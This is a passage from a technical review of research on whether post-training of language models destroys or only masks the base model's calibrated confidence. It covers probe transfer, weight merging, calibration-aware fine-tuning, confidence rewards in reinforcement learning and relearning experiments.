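| Test statements | Instruct model's own probe | Probe from the base model | Difference in points |
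|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 94.65% | 95.91% | +1.26 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | +3.76 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | +3.45 |
| Animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | −2.29 |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.18% | 95.13% | −1.05 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | −1.61 |

On the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the differences ran from −0.37 to +2.15 points. Experiments on Mistral 7B gave the same picture.

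Du and colleagues also tested whether the models use the direction. They added it to the activations while the model processed a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and checked whether the label flipped. They scored the effect as a share of the largest possible change. For example, if the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false" averages −0.8 on false statements and steering raises it to 0.8, the effect is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. When they steered the Instruct model with the base model's direction, the effect ranged from 0.66 to 0.90, always within 0.04 of the effect of the Instruct model's own direction.

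The success is more convincing because this kind of test can fail. Du and colleagues ran the same procedure for refusal, a behaviour that post-training deliberately changes. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Removing the Instruct model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Post-training therefore moved the refusal representation but left the other roughly where it was.

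The truth probes do not test degrees of confidence. The statements are simple and unambiguous, and a probe is scored only on whether it correctly classifies each one as true or false. A post-trained model could still separate true statements from false ones but lose the difference between a statement to which the base model gave a probability of 0.55 and one to which it gave 0.95.

Individual readings also appear to have changed in Du and colleagues' results. On city locations, the base model's probe classified about 81.06% of statements correctly from the base model's activations and about 95.91% from the Instruct model's, so its classification must have changed for at least about 15% of statements. The direction survived post-training, but these statements' positions along it changed, perhaps because the tuned model handles the labelling task better. If the base model's individual credences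 can be recovered, it would have to be from something other than this probe's classifications.

Other probes have kept working after heavier training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. Post-training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set. A visible change in a representation therefore doesn't mean that a probe has stopped working.

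Tsatsos also shows why a successful transfer can be less impressive than it looks. On prompts written so that harmless requests also contained alarming words, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On the separate set, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe that mostly detects certain words will transfer well between any two models given the same words. A confidence probe could transfer well for the same reason if it learned to recognise obscure topics.

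Confidence itself may transfer less well from a base model to its post-trained version. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) trained confidence estimators on a base model's attempts at question-answering tasks and tested them on attempts by a version trained with reinforcement learning to act as an agent. Existing estimators did poorly, which the paper attributes mainly to the shift caused by that training. Activations from the two models occupied visibly different regions. The paper's own estimator reached an average AUROC of 0.721 and an ECE of 0.069 over four datasets, so a usable signal remained, but a probe trained on the base model could not simply be reused to detect it. Part of the shift may come from the text rather than the weights, since each model's activations were recorded on its own attempts. Tsatsos avoided this by giving every model exactly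 the same tokens.

### The claim that uncertainty disappears from the activations

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, ask whether miscalibrated reasoning models have lost their uncertainty or still encode it but fail to express it. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of each TriviaQA question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and tested the probes on a random fifth of the questions. They conclude that models trained only with reinforcement learning, or only by fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, partially lose information about whether they will answer correctly from their activations. Models that were fine-tuned this way and then trained with reinforcement learning seemed to gain some.

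If that were right, it would be the most direct evidence so far that post-training can destroy credences. But the probe accuracies in the May 2025 version of the paper are almost all identical to a different quantity, the share of TriviaQA questions that the models themselves answered correctly:

| Reasoning model | Starting model: "probe accuracy" | Starting model: TriviaQA accuracy | Reasoning model: "probe accuracy" | Reasoning model: TriviaQA accuracy |
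|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 68.1% | 68.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero | 54.5% | 54.5% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9% | 45.4% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% |

Nine of the ten figures match to the decimal. They also make no sense as results on a task with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero got 15.5% of the questions right, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have scored about 84.5%, but the paper reports 15.5% for its probe.

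The paper probably printed the models' accuracies where the probes' accuracies should have gone. A broken probe that always predicted "right" would score exactly the model's accuracy on the questions it was tested on, but that is a much less likely explanation for matches this close. The model accuracies come from all 17,944 questions and the probe accuracies from a random fifth of them, so the two figures would typically differ by around half a point. The table gives no evidence about the activations, and the paper has no other support for its conclusion that uncertainty is lost from them.

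What remains is a result about outputs. Yao and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among ten sampled answers:

| Model | Post-training for reasoning | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning | 0.110 | 0.183 |
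| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning | 0.112 | 0.127 |

These changes are modest, come from four models and one dataset, and are compatible with both masking and destruction. The fall in accuracy isn't clear evidence of lost knowledge either, because in about 15% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong TriviaQA responses the model's reasoning repeated itself, sometimes without reaching an answer.

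There is also some reason to doubt that training like DeepMath-Zero's would erase much. Yao and colleagues themselves found that its weights differ from its base model's by, on average, about a fortieth as much as Qwen3-14B's differ from its own base model's. Tsatsos excluded models post-trained only with reinforcement learning from the transfer study because their activations had barely moved from the base model's (the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.9998). This is only a hint, because small changes to weights can have large effects on behaviour. A correct version of the probing experiment would be much stronger evidence.

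### Human doubt and the stability of beliefs

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered in an earlier study. They trained a linear probe on each layer of each model to predict how uncertain those adults had been, measured either by how widely their answers were spread over the four options or by how long they took to answer.

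The spread of people's answers was easier to predict from the activations than their response times in nearly every model, and it generally became easier to predict in later layers. The activations also matched human uncertainty better than the output probabilities did. In Gemma 2 9B, the best probe correlated at about 0.6 with the spread of human answers, compared with 0.32 for the best measure computed from the output. Instruction tuning weakened the match between the output and human uncertainty, and worsened calibration on many of the multiple-choice measures.

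These findings don't establish that tuning hides an uncertainty that the activations retain. Moore and colleagues plot the probes' results for base and tuned models at every layer and shade the gap, but they don't discuss how tuning affected those results. The comparison between probes and outputs also favours the probes, because they were trained on the human data and the output measures were not. Most importantly, the probes predict people's uncertainty, which may differ from the model's. A question that puzzles people may be easy for a model trained many times on the relevant encyclopedia article, so a probe could detect that the question is hard for people even if the model has no doubt about the answer.

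Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closer to comparing credences, because they compare base and tuned models on the same individual propositions. They measure how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. Their first probe gives each statement probabilities for true, false and neither, and the model counts as believing a statement if "true" gets the most. A second probe reads the sentence "Given x, P", where P is a believed statement and x is another statement the model doesn't reject, and estimates how probable P is in light of x. The stability of P is the share of such statements x that leave P's probability above a threshold, the lowest probability that the first probe gave to any believed statement.

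Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, believed 629 of the test statements about the locations of cities and did not reject 1,213. Each belief was therefore tested against the 1,212 other statements that the model did not reject, and a belief that stayed above the threshold for 1,000 of them would have a stability of 0.83.

Stability was related to probability but distinct from it. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with nearly equal probabilities and had a simulated user challenge the model three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the tuned models shifted more on the less stable belief of each pair, although the effect was clearly different from zero in only 11 of them.

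An appendix repeats the analysis on the 12 matching base models, comparing the beliefs that each base model shares with its tuned version. The tuned model's beliefs were more stable on average in 28 of the 36 comparisons, though the difference varied a lot and was negative in several cases. This fits the general pattern of models becoming more confident in post-training, and suggests that the change goes deeper than the output layer.

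This comparison can't show whether the old credences survive. Dies and colleagues compared stability, not the probabilities themselves. They also left out every statement that only one of the two models believed, and the largest changes in credence should be among those statements. Because they trained a separate probe for each model, with its own threshold, some of the difference could come from the probes. They regard the probabilities as estimates of how strongly the activations support a statement, and don't claim to have observed the model's credences directly.

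### Where the overconfidence arises

If post-training only sharpened the probabilities in the last step of the computation, the old credences might still be present in the activations just before it. One known mechanism that could do this is "entropy neurons", which are last-layer neurons that write strongly to the activations but in directions that have almost no direct effect on any token's logit. They act through the normalisation step just before the logits, which rescales the activations to a standard length. If the part of the activations that determines the logits has length 3, and the entropy neurons add a part of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length is 5. After rescaling to length 1, the first part has length 0.6 instead of the 1 it would have without the neurons. Every logit shrinks by the same factor, as it would with a temperature of 1.67.

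Post-training could make a model overconfident by weakening its entropy neurons. Du and colleagues tested this in the Llama and Mistral models and in Llama 2 7B, picking the ten neurons in each model that best fit the description of an entropy neuron. The base and tuned models shared most of these neurons, and the shared neurons' weights had very similar properties in both. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

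This makes the simplest version of the masking hypothesis less likely, and agrees with the finding that the best temperature for Llama 2 Chat 70B varied widely between tasks. But the comparison covers only the neurons' weights, and how much a neuron shrinks the logits also depends on how strongly it fires, which earlier layers control. Post-training could therefore have made the same neurons fire less without changing their output weights. Measuring their activity on the same questions before and after post-training would show whether it did.

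In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that the overconfidence in stated numbers has a different origin. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using a prompt that didn't mention confidence. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the share of correct solutions with a correlation of 0.80. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how confident it was that it could solve each problem, and a second probe predicted the number it gave. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. The information in the activations about the chance of success seems to have little influence on the confidence the model states.

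When the model only rated its confidence, the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 with the difference between high-accuracy and low-accuracy activations. When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity was negative, falling as low as −0.63.

Miao and Ungar also tested whether the direction for stated confidence survives post-training. They extracted it from base models by prompting for high and low confidence on the same questions, and added it in varying amounts to the activations of the tuned versions. The strength is a fraction of the activations' average length. The table shows the average confidence that the tuned models then stated, in percent:

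| Tuned model | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | No steering | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 38.6 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.6 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 90.2 |

Miao and Ungar find that the direction along which a base model's stated confidence varies still controls the stated confidence of its tuned version. They take this as a sign that tuned models are overconfident because they fail to read out a signal they still have. The experiment supports only part of that, because the accuracy signal is the one that matters for whether credences survive. By their own account, that signal is nearly independent of the one for stated confidence, and they did not test the base models' accuracy probe on the tuned models.

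They corrected the models' stated confidence by steering it, on each question, towards the accuracy probe's estimate. On maths problems, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe was trained and calibrated on the models' known success rates, which partly explains the good calibration.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces stated confidence from one token to the next. In Gemma 3 27B, steering experiments found two key positions, one next to the answer and one where the model is about to give its confidence. The researchers then disrupted the model's assessment of the answer by corrupting the answer's activations. Restoring the original activations at only the later position brought the stated confidence back almost completely. The earlier position became important first, which suggests that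 the model assesses the answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result beside the answer, and retrieves it when asked. The paper presents this as one of several overlapping mechanisms.

This narrows down where to look for a credence from before post-training. If the stored assessment still distinguishes the answers the base model doubted from those it was sure of, the credence is lost during retrieval, and a probe at the position next to the answer should find the difference. If the stored assessment is already high for every answer, the overconfidence arises before retrieval. Finding out which happens would require running the same experiment on a base model and the assistant trained from it.

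### Does a probe find a credence?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that even if a probe trained on an assistant's activations predicts very well which answers are right, this doesn't show that it has found the model's credences. They compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. When the uncle predicts a rise, the investor bets on a fall and does well. The investor's forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's opinions. Similarly, the probe's training penalizes the probe for inaccurate probabilities but not the underlying model, so the probe learns to turn whatever it finds in the activations into accurate forecasts.

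The same point applies to calibration. Probes are usually trained to minimise a proper loss, which pushes them towards calibration whatever the model is like. Suppose a probe can detect from an assistant's activations only whether a question is about geography or history, and the assistant gets 90% of geography questions and 50% of history questions right. The probe would learn to output 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for history. With equal numbers of each, it would be perfectly calibrated with an AUROC of 0.74, like the base model that gave half its answers 0.9 and half 0.5, even if the assistant were equally sure of every answer.

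Levinstein and Herrmann add that labels can't single out truth, because many other properties coincide with it on any set of clear-cut statements. A probe may have learned to detect statements that are true and commonly believed, or true and easy to check online, and their own probes failed on negated sentences. Training without labels doesn't help measure degrees of belief. One such method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe so that its outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1. To stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, the method adds a penalty equal to the square of the smaller output. This penalty is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 but 0.0001 for outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes every output towards 0 or 1 whatever the model's credences are.

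They say the uncle's case lacks use, because he buys stocks based on his own forecasts and ignores the investor's. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they require that a pattern of activations carry information about the property it represents, that the system use the pattern for its task, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent. Miao and Ungar's accuracy direction carries the required information, but it is doubtful that the model uses it, since it hardly affects the confidence that the model states. There is better evidence that the model uses Du and colleagues' truth direction, because adding it changes the model's answers.

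One reply is that a linear probe is too simple to work out the answers itself, so the information must already be in the activations. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the geography example needs only a linear probe. Another reply is that the objection matters more for showing that a credence is masked than for showing that it has not been destroyed. A masked credence is one the assistant still has as a credence, and establishing that requires evidence of how the assistant uses it. To show that the credence has not been destroyed, it is enough to recover the base model's numbers from the assistant without supplying them, whatever one calls them.

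Recovering those numbers requires better controls than the usual test of right and wrong answers. One is to train the probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the assistant, as Du and colleagues did for truth, so that the probe can't learn which questions the assistant gets wrong. Another is to train the probe to predict the probability that the base model gave each answer, instead of whether the answer was right. Training then doesn't reward the probe for being more accurate than the base model's own probabilities.

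In a strict test, researchers would train a probe on the base model's activations to predict the base model's own probability for each answer. They would then freeze the probe, run it on the assistant's activations for the same text, and compare its output with the base model's probability for every answer, on subjects left out of the probe's training. They would also run two comparison probes with the same target, one given only the text and one given the activations of an unrelated model of similar ability. If the average distance from the base model's probabilities were 0.05 using the assistant's activations and 0.06 using the unrelated model's, the probe would have found little more than the difficulty of the questions. If the unrelated model's distance were 0.15 instead, that would be good evidence that something specific to the base model had survived.

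Failure would be harder to interpret because post-training can move a representation without erasing it, and a frozen probe might miss it in its new position. Researchers could allow for this by fitting a linear map between the two models' activations on a separate set of questions. But a flexible map can also carry over information about the base model, as a lookup table could, so the map would have to work on unrelated subjects too.

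Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Dies and colleagues match propositions one by one but compare their stability. Du and colleagues transfer probes between models but score them on true and false statements. The closest method is Tan and colleagues' linear map from an assistant's final hidden states to its base model's, but they evaluated it by calibration error rather than answer by answer.

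## Changing the weights to restore calibration

Rescaling, questioning and probing all leave the post-trained model's weights unchanged. Researchers can also change the weights and check whether the base model's calibration returns. This could uncover credences that the other methods miss, but only if the change doesn't itself copy them from the base model.

### Averaging the base and tuned weights

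The simplest change moves the weights part of the way back to their values before post-training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) first measured the effect of post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 29.8% after instruction tuning, but its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.64. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma 3 models rose from about 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

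Hu and colleagues then blended the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_tuned

A λ of 0.9 gives the base model a 10% weight, so the merged model keeps nine-tenths of the change that post-training made. The main results come from merging along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, which gives nearly the same numbers. Merging requires no training or labelled questions. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the merged Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.198 for the tuned model and 0.025 for the base model. It was also slightly more accurate than the tuned model, at 51.0% against 50.7%.

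Other models recovered much less. The table shows ECE on MMLU-Pro, and the share of prompts on which the model followed explicit instructions, such as a minimum length:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, 10% base weight | Instructions followed, tuned | Instructions followed, 10% base weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.059 | 0.191 | 0.064 | 73% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.063 | 0.451 | 0.277 | 71% | 57% |
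| Gemma 3 27B | 0.037 | 0.478 | 0.341 | 81% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.024 | 0.533 | 0.430 | 77% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.024 | 0.642 | 0.527 | 70% | 61% |

Moving Llama's weights a small step towards the base model restored almost all of its calibration, but it also removed about half of the instruction-following skill that post-training had added (the base model scored 8%). The overconfidence therefore disappeared along with much of the effect of post-training.

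Merging is a poor test of whether credences survived post-training, because the merged model may get them from the base model. Suppose post-training had destroyed every difference in confidence, so that the tuned model's top answer always leads its rival by 5 logits, while in the base model the lead is 0.4 for doubtful answers (a probability of 0.6) and 2.2 for safe ones (0.9). If averaging the weights simply averaged the logits, an even blend would have leads of 2.7 and 3.6, or probabilities of 0.94 and 0.97. The merged model would rank the answers just as the base model does, although the tuned model had only added the same 2.5 logits to every lead. Real networks aren't this simple, but the example shows why even an answer-by-answer match between the merged model and the base model would not be evidence that the credences had survived.

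The merged model may not have the base model's credences. A merged Gemma 3 12B with 60% weight on the base model got 44.3% of MMLU-Pro questions right, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the tuned one. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes a model into a narrow region of low loss, where it is overconfident, and that merging moves it back towards a broader one. They have no formal theory of why merged models outperform the two models they combine.

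### Retraining the tuned model alone

A fairer test starts from the tuned model and never consults the base model. Xiao and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence on multiple-choice questions to preference collapse, do this with what they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They took four models that had been through RLHF or DPO and trained them to predict the correct letter on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. The loss is the ordinary log loss. A model that puts 0.99 on a wrong letter has a loss of at least 4.6 on that question, so lowering its confidence on doubtful questions reduces the average. They then tested the models on other questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table shows ECE:

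| Model | Same datasets: tuned | One temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: tuned | One temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |

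Fine-tuning beat a single fitted temperature every time on the same datasets. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning was clearly better for two models, about equal for one and worse for one. Accuracy rose a little in most cases.

Xiao and colleagues explain when this can work by comparing a model with the most accurate one that has an ECE of zero. A less accurate model is in the "calibratable" regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A more accurate model is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error has to remain. They place preference-tuned models in the calibratable regime. When they also trained the Llama model to predict the text of the questions, its accuracy on the same datasets rose from 62% to 83%, and its ECE was 0.090 despite an added penalty for calibration error. They take this to mean that the model had entered the non-calibratable regime.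 On ARC-Challenge its accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%.

The boundary between the calibratable and non-calibratable regimes depends on what a network can learn. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy brings the ECE to zero without changing any answers, as when the engineer in the earlier example mapped 0.99 to 0.70. If a network could learn that mapping, it could have an ECE of zero at any accuracy, and the non-calibratable regime would be empty. The two regimes are therefore better understood as describing what fine-tuning can reach from a given starting point. Which regime a model is in doesn't tell us whether its credences survived post-training, since a model could be easy to calibrate after losing every credence it had.

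### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which a model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and receives the reward

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score of that one answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

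p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when the stated probability q equals p, the chance that the answer is right, and it then equals p². The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average score of 0.36, while stating 0.99 gives 0.21.

Not every proper score works here. If the penalty were the log loss, a model that honestly stated a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score, which has an upper limit, avoids this problem.

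They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer with certainty. A second copy received the usual reward for correct answers only. The table shows results for stated confidence:

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
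|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. It started from the base model, whose stated confidence was already close to useless, so it didn't restore anything. The result shows that reinforcement learning for reasoning need not produce overconfident statements, and that a model can learn to state its confidence well even if it previously couldn't.

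RLCR may have partly taught the model to put into words uncertainty it already had. In the copy trained only for correctness, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly higher than that of the RLCR model's stated confidence. On the other datasets its AUROC was only 0.60, so RLCR seems to have added something there. Prompting alone helped little. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained copy to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

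Two successors from 2026 come closer to testing whether calibration can be repaired, because they also train released models that already state high confidence in almost everything. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

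Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples. If πᵢ is the probability of stating the value cᵢ, uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all values, then the training signal that raises or lowers cᵢ is

πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 0.95 and 0.21 for stating 0.3. When a model that only ever states one of these two numbers says 0.3 half the time, the training signal in favour of 0.3 is about 0.11. When it says 0.3 only 1% of the time, the signal falls to 0.004, although 0.3 is still much better. Overconfidence can therefore persist even when the reward penalises it.

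To get around this, Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average over all 50 equals the success rate of 0.6. They pick the training examples so that every target value is equally common. The added round improved both calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods, one of which keeps the reasoning of a model trained for correctness fixed and trains only its confidence. Because the targets come from the model's success rate, the resulting confidences reflect its current abilities and have no particular connection to the base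 model's credences.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, got a different result from RLCR on the same model. RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.76 on maths problems, but only from 0.65 to 0.66 on other subjects. The two teams used different training problems, which may explain the disagreement. Lee and Lee's method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It penalises the model for being confident in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and, when the answer is right, for any gap between its confidence in the reasoning and in the answer. On the other subjects, Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.17 with this method and 0.22 with RLCR.

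Part of that gain may come from a general lowering of confidence, because with the extra penalties a model no longer scores highest by stating its true chance of being right. If both penalties had a weight of 1, the highest-scoring confidence for an answer with a 50% chance of being right would be 0.4. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new method cut the ECE on other subjects from 0.20 to 0.16 but left the AUROC at 0.54.

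### Fast relearning

Suppose that training an assistant on a few hundred examples restores its calibration on thousands of other questions to the base model's level. The examples contain almost no information about those other questions, so the assistant must already have had whatever now separates its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. It is natural to conclude that the training only removed a mask.

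The argument shows that the assistant still had useful information, but that information need not have been the old credence. The assistant's activations might contain signs of how obscure a name is or how long a calculation will take, and a few hundred examples could teach it to turn those signs into a percentage. That would be a new skill built on old information, like that of the probe that learned to output 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for history. Calibration could return just as fast this way as it would if the old credence had survived.

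How quickly a model relearns also depends on how easy the information is to reach. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied this in small networks trained on artificial sequences generated by a randomly changing hidden state. This setup lets researchers calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about the state. The team then post-trained the networks with rewards that depended on only one part of the state, and examined what happened to the information about the rest. They call that information erased if a linear probe can no longer recover it, rerouted if a probe can recover it but the network's choices no longer depend on it, and rescaled if the network still uses it but it accounts for less of the variation in the activations.

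Supervised fine-tuning mostly changed how the network used the information rather than erasing it. A probe could still recover the part that helps predict the next symbol 98% as well as before, but the network's choices responded to the ignored information only 15% as strongly. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty had a similar effect, while with the penalty the choices kept using the information. Li and colleagues erased information almost completely only with 50,000 steps of strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and only when neither the reward nor next-symbol prediction needed that information. Language models with public weights showed the same gap between what a probe could recover and what the model's choices depended on.

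These results make masking more plausible, because rerouted information is close to what a masked credence would be. But the information Li and colleagues tracked was irrelevant to the reward, such as which of several equally good answers the original network preferred. A credence in an answer is relevant, because the chance that the answer is right determines its expected reward. Rescaling may also slow relearning, since a new readout should need more training to pick up information that accounts for little of the variation. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

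### Retraining on some topics and testing on others

In a better experiment, researchers would retrain an assistant's confidence on some topics, say geography and chemistry, using correct answers and never the base model's probabilities. They would then compare its confidence with the base model's, answer by answer, on other topics, such as history and law. If post-training had put a single mask over all topics, the retraining should remove it everywhere, and the assistant's confidence on history and law should match the base model's again.

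The most informative answers would be those on which the base model was miscalibrated. Suppose the base model gave a credence of 0.5 to its answers about medieval battles but got 80% of them right, and the assistant gives the same answers. If the assistant has learned to judge its own accuracy, it should state about 0.8. If it states 0.5 instead, that is hard to explain as a newly learned skill, because nothing in the geography and chemistry training rewarded underconfidence about battles.

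As in the strict probe test, researchers would need to run the same procedure on an unrelated assistant of similar ability for comparison. A failure would be ambiguous, because post-training may mask confidence differently in each subject, in which case training on geography might leave confidence about history masked.

Several studies have done the first half of this experiment, and the closest is *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). It reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence in three domains improved its calibration and discrimination on TruthfulQA and on medical and legal questions, none of which were in its training. The model couldn't have improved its discrimination just by lowering every confidence equally. But the training taught it to report how consistent its own answers were after post-training,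 so its new confidences may not be the base model's credences. OpenAI has not released the base model, so outsiders can't compare the two.

Xiao and colleagues' test on ARC-Challenge separates topics less well, since OpenBookQA, one of their training sets, also covers elementary science. Damani and colleagues separated the topics better, and RLCR's gains carried over from HotpotQA to six other datasets, but their model had no earlier post-training to undo. All these studies score confidence against correct answers. None appears to have compared it with the base model's confidence on questions left out of training, so they can show that calibration generalises but not that the base model's credences came back.

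### What reversed training leaves behind

Even if retraining made an assistant behave like its base model again, the two could still differ internally. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models towards a behaviour, trained them back, and then looked for traces of the first stage. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on safe responses to harmful requests and then on unsafe ones, stopping when its rate of safe responses was within half a percentage point of its original rate.

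The probabilities, however, had not returned to their original values. Huang and colleagues computed the average log probability per token that the model gave to the safe responses from the first stage. It was −1.38 before any of this training. After the reversal, it was −1.15 if the first stage had lasted 128 steps and −1.04 if it had lasted 1,024. In the 1,024-step case, a typical token was about 40% more likely than at the start. The models also relearned the first behaviour faster after a longer first stage. Experiments on the sentiment of film reviews and on harmful advice gave similar results.

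Some of this trace may come from the reversal. In the sentiment experiment, for instance, the model was trained on positive reviews and then on negative ones, and training on any reviews should make review-like text more probable. Most of the increase was already present after the shortest first stage. The smaller, further increase with longer first stages is harder to explain this way, unless those stages also needed longer reversals.

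*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found a similar effect in the internal representations of small neural networks. The two networks in each pair trained first on different classes, then on the same data. Most pairs came to behave alike but kept measurably different representations, even after 50,000 further updates on shared data. Linear probes did about equally well on both networks in a pair, so comparing probe accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

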